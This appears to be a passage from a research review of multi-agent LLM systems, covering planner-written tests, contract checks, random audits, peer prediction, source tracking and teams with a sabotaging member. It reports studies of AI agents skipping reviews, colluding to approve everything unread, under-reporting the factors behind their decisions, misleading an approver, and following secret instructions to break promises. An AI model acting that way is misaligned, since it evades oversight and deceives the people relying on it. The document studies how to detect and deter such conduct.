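Whether criticism helps depends on the kind of task. On two open-ended tasks, where almost any well-formed answer earns some score, the first round of review made the solution worse in 17 of 30 runs (57%). On two tasks with strict rules, review raised the share of solutions that obeyed the rules from 0% to 47% on one task and 73% on the other. These tasks were the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and a problem that asks for as many numbers as possible from 1 to 100 with no three evenly spaced.

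If the chosen items exceed the weight limit, a reviewer can point this out and the agent can remove one. If a route is just longer than necessary, no single step is wrong, so the reviewer can offer only general advice, and a rewrite may lose a good solution. An agent that has broken a strict rule also risks nothing by rewriting, because its solution is worthless until it obeys the rule.

The conference abstract of *The Interaction Tax* attributes the 57% to agents converging on one answer. But those runs used Gemini in every role, so they can't show a loss of diversity between models.

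Mixed teams did better than one model on one strict task and worse on another. Their debates produced a valid knapsack solution in all 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for one model. On the number task, they produced no valid solutions, compared with 6 of 10 for one model. Ann and colleagues explain that excess weight is easier to find than three evenly spaced numbers among many. But their one-model reviews helped more with the numbers than with the knapsack, which doesn't fit that explanation.

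*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise reports that denser communication makes agents converge too early when they generate ideas. As a compromise, Ann and colleagues suggest that agents share scores or causes of failure instead of whole solutions, but they didn't test this.

### Checks written in advance

A reviewer that chooses its own checks may check too little. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which the planner divides a task into parts and writes tests for each, either as short Python programs or as instructions for a checking agent. A part must pass all its tests before the next agent receives it. If it fails, the agent that produced it sees why and tries again. After three failures, the planner revises the plan.

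The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the five sets of tasks. GPT-4.1 planned and the weaker GPT-4o-mini did the work.

| Tasks | GPT-4.1 alone | Team without checks | Team with a general checker | VeriMAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about several news articles | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| Hard programming tasks | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| School mathematics | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
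| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

Replacing a general checker with the planner's tests added about 12 points on hard programming and Olympiad mathematics, but almost nothing on the news questions, where the planner mostly had to describe the checks in words. VeriMAP's lead over GPT-4.1 working alone was much smaller, at three of the 74 problems on the programming tasks.

Passing the tests was still weak evidence that an answer was right. On the programming tasks, 23% of VeriMAP's results were wrong but had passed, compared with 72% for the team with a general checker. On Olympiad mathematics, the figure for VeriMAP was 55%. The tests also rejected correct programs in 22% of cases. A planner that overlooks a requirement will probably leave it out of the tests too. In the example where a planner forgot to restrict which files a program could read, its own tests might well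 have approved the unsafe code.

*Maat* (Elina, 2026) tested checks that use no language model. A developer writes a contract of rules the workflow must follow, and an ordinary program checks each handoff against it. If an agent applies a 40% discount where the contract allows 10%, the program stops the handoff before another agent issues the invoice. Elina planted errors in simulated workflows, such as invoicing and insurance claims, that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

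Of the 94 runs the program stopped, 58 had a real defect, one involved an agent rightly asking for help, and 35 were false alarms. Eight of the false alarms happened because the program treated a legitimately empty answer, such as a patient with no allergies, as missing information. The first version of the paper counted false alarms as successes in several workflows. In the corrected results, checking improved scores by 8–29% in five of six workflows if false alarms are excluded. If they count as failed work, checked teams did worse than unchecked ones in four of the six.

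Justified stops saved money when they came early, because the later agents never ran. But a contract covers only what its author thought to specify, so a false statement that breaks no rule passes.

### Random audits

Tests and contracts can catch bad work, but they give a reviewer no reason to review carefully. A designer can create one by auditing some of its work at random and penalising skipped reviews. If skipping saves *c*, the penalty is *P* and every audit detects a skipped review, skipping stops paying when the audit rate reaches

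***c*/*P*.**

With a review that costs 4 and a penalty of 40, the break-even rate is 10%.

Real audits also penalise some careful reviewers. Suppose the designer audits a reviewer by slipping in programs with known defects. A reviewer that approves everything misses all of them, but one that reviews properly still misses one in ten. Working carefully therefore avoids only nine-tenths of the expected penalty, and the break-even rate becomes 4/(0.9 × *P*):

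| Penalty | Break-even audit rate |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 56% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 40 | 11% |
| 200 | 2.2% |

Rare audits with large penalties use fewer resources, but *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that payments vary sharply when audits are rare and that many rounds have no audit. With six agents and a 5% chance of auditing each, 74% of rounds have none.

The number of random audits needed to catch a reviewer that skips a given share of its reviews doesn't depend on how many reviews it does. *IMMACULATE* (2026) makes this point about companies that might secretly serve customers a cheaper model. If a reviewer skips one review in ten and audits detect every skipped review they check, 29 audits have a 95% chance of catching it. If audits detect only one in a hundred of the skipped reviews they check, the same chance requires about 3,000 audits.

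The rule for choosing what to audit also matters. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models reported which factors had influenced a decision. Under one rule, proportional auditing, five models more often denied the influence of factors that had affected the decision, though the researchers consider this result only suggestive. An agent can learn to report less if its reports affect what the auditor inspects.

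Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested random audits with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed deals and a risk manager that decided whether to approve them. In their model, a trader gains *V* if a bad deal goes through and loses *L* if an audit exposes it. If honest and misleading reports take equal effort, the trader no longer gains by lying once the chance of detection reaches *V*/(*V* + *L*). Few bad deals got through at any level of auditing, even when the risk manager checked only a small random selection of claims. But the risk manager also rejected unclear proposals that lacked checkable claims, and those rejections may have stopped more bad deals than the audits did.

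A deployed model's weights are usually fixed, so audit results would have to feed into its training or into the developer's choice of which agents to keep. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system that uses virtual money to choose which agents to keep. Agents bid for the chance to act, earn money when their actions help complete a task, and may drop out if they keep losing it. On one set of mathematics problems, a group of Llama 3.1 agents improved from 15.9% to 57% correct after practice, compared with 51.9% for a single agent. The researchers have not yet compared such groups with single agents on equal computing budgets, but they plan to.

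### Scoring agents against each other

An auditor needs some way to find out what the right answer was. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, avoids this by scoring a report according to how well it predicts another agent's report. One version uses the score

log P(peer's report, given the agent's report) − log P(peer's report).

Suppose half of all programs are defective, and two reviewers each judge correctly 90% of the time, independently. Without any other information, either verdict from the second reviewer is equally likely. Given the first reviewer's verdict, the second will match it with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Using logarithms to base 2, a reviewer earns 0.71 when the verdicts match and loses 1.47 when they don't. If the scoring system keeps using these probabilities, the average scores are:

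| What the reviewers do | Average score for each |
| --- | --- |
| Both review properly | +0.32 |
| One reviews properly, the other guesses | −0.38 |
| Both approve everything | +0.71 |
| Both judge by whether the code has comments | +0.71 |

A reviewer gains 0.70 by reviewing properly if its partner does too. But both get a higher reward if they both approve everything unread. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that honest reporting is only one of many equilibria in such schemes, and that uninformative equilibria can give rewards at least as high.

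Later versions compare reports across many tasks, which can remove the reward for always giving the same answer, but they don't solve the problem of reviewers who judge by the comments. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider students who grade each other's essays and can coordinate on something easy to see, such as length or formatting. They prove that a general-purpose method relying only on the agents' reports can't guarantee that honest effort is the most rewarding equilibrium.

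Language models may fail in the same way without acting strategically. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) states the standard assumption that honest agents' evidence is independent given the true answer. Two copies of one model with the same blind spot violate this assumption and earn a reward for agreeing on the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme if trusted graders are available. A trusted grader marks a random selection of the work. Students earn a reward for agreeing with that grader and receive a fixed payment for the rest. This scheme gives stronger incentives than the peer-prediction methods Gao and colleagues examined and needs fewer trusted grades, because a student's best choice does not depend on what other students do.

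Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried peer prediction on language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, then used peer-prediction scores to train it to prefer better ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the model that estimated the probabilities for the scores had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

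Peer prediction sometimes failed when many participants were deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter model estimating the probabilities, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. A much smaller estimator did better, and the method often worked with just one honest and one deceptive model. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but not in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge higher scores went with lower accuracy (−0.56). Peer prediction took roughly two to three times as much computing as evaluation with a judge. The deceptive models gave wrong answers on purpose, so the experiments don't show whether peer prediction makes a lazy reviewer work harder.

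### Recording what was copied

If a team records where each output came from, it can avoid counting copies as independent evidence. In the earlier example, five of nine votes repeated one source, so the majority was right only 70% of the time. If the team counts the five copies as one vote, it has five independent votes, and the majority is right 84% of the time.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models notice such copying. In each of 100 fictional cases, five pages made the same claim but all relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in 96 cases and GPT-4o in 72, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

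A record doesn't help if the next agent can't interpret it. In 22 of 30 cases, GPT-4o-mini still called the claim established after receiving a map of which page cited which. It never did so when it instead received the plain conclusion that the evidence went back to one weak source.

An agent's conclusion about its sources also has to reach the next agent. When asked directly, GPT-4o judged the sources correctly in 97 of 100 cases. But when the next agent saw only GPT-4o's written summary, it called the claim established in 76 answers. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced this to 3. Given correct labels, four OpenAI models made no such mistake in 400 answers, and they accepted the well-supported claim in all 384 comparison cases. Wrong labels would presumably mislead them just as effectively.

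In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents in five-stage pipelines added fewer unsupported claims when each claim was passed on with its source, evidence and support status. Many existing systems record sources or tool use, but few connect these records across agents, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026).

### Mixing model families

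Records can reveal copied outputs, but not blind spots that agents share. Rewarding agents individually doesn't remove these blind spots. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents bet their own virtual money on questions, and accurate agents gained more to bet with. The agents still tended to be right or wrong on the same questions.

Using different model families might help. On six tasks where the three models' scores clearly differed, Ann and colleagues found that each model did best on two. Every one-model team scored zero on at least one task, while the mixed team never did. In a controlled comparison on three tasks, mixing models raised the average score by 0.19. Leaving out one of those tasks, a problem named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, cut the gain to 0.01. GPT-4o gave the same simple answer to that problem every time, and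 that answer beat most of the other models' answers.

Most of the measured benefit therefore came from including one model that happened to have a good answer. The team could use that answer because a program scored every solution. Without such a score, a mixed team may choose a wrong answer even when one of its models has the right one.

### Do teams correct a member that fails its part?

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had teams of four GPT-5.4 mini agents cook soup in a video game while chatting. In most of the 720 games, one agent had secret instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. It either promised one thing and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left ingredients in inconvenient places. Breaking promises is the closest of these to free-riding, though the agent that did so kept busy with other tasks.

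The other agents named the misbehaving agent in at least 88% of games for each type of misbehaviour. They named it and described the problem in the same message less often, in 61% of games with the promise-breaker, 54% with the agent that took over jobs and 31% with the one that misplaced ingredients. Teams recovered most clearly from the promise-breaker. They couldn't reform it, because its behaviour was fixed, but in nearly half of their corrections the speaker changed its own plan to cover the missing work. Heo and colleagues argue that recovery requires both naming the agent and describing the problem. However, problems that were easier to fix may also have been easier to describe.

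The researchers also varied how closely they instructed the agents to monitor each other. Under the milder instruction, agents had to point out problems and question the relevant teammate. Under the stronger one, they also had to identify who was causing them. The table shows the average number of soups served.

| Misbehaviour | Milder monitoring | Stronger monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
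| Breaking promises | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Taking over others' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplacing ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

With stronger monitoring, teams made 2.1 more soups in the worst case, when a member misplaced ingredients. Healthy teams made 3 fewer, because agents blamed each other for ordinary delays and interrupted each other's work. If misplaced ingredients were the only danger, stronger monitoring would increase the average number of soups only if more than about 59% of teams had a member who misplaced them. Needless interruptions alone don't explain why healthy teams under stronger monitoring did worse than teams with either of the first two kinds of culprit.

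### When one agent is the better choice

None of the team arrangements that Ann and colleagues tested beat single agents on average. The comparison was demanding because it used the best of four single-agent methods on each task. Still, one of those methods was to have one model make eight separate attempts and keep the best, which requires no communication.

A strong agent may also do better by keeping work than by handing it to a weaker one. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 alone answered 84.4% of the news questions correctly. When it planned for VeriMAP and GPT-4o-mini searched, the team answered 64.6% correctly. A lone agent also has an advantage when each step depends on the last, as in the Minecraft planning task, or when the work requires keeping the whole goal in view, as in the sepsis program.

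On easy or low-stakes work, a team may not be worth using even if it never fails. Suppose a lone agent uses 10 units and fails 10% of the time. A lead agent with helpers would use 38.5 units, by Kim and colleagues' estimate. Even if that team never failed, it would be worth using only if each failure by the lone agent lost more than 285 units. The threshold rises to 1,275 units if the lone agent also runs a test that uses 3 units and catches 80% of its failures, assuming that fixing them requires no additional units.
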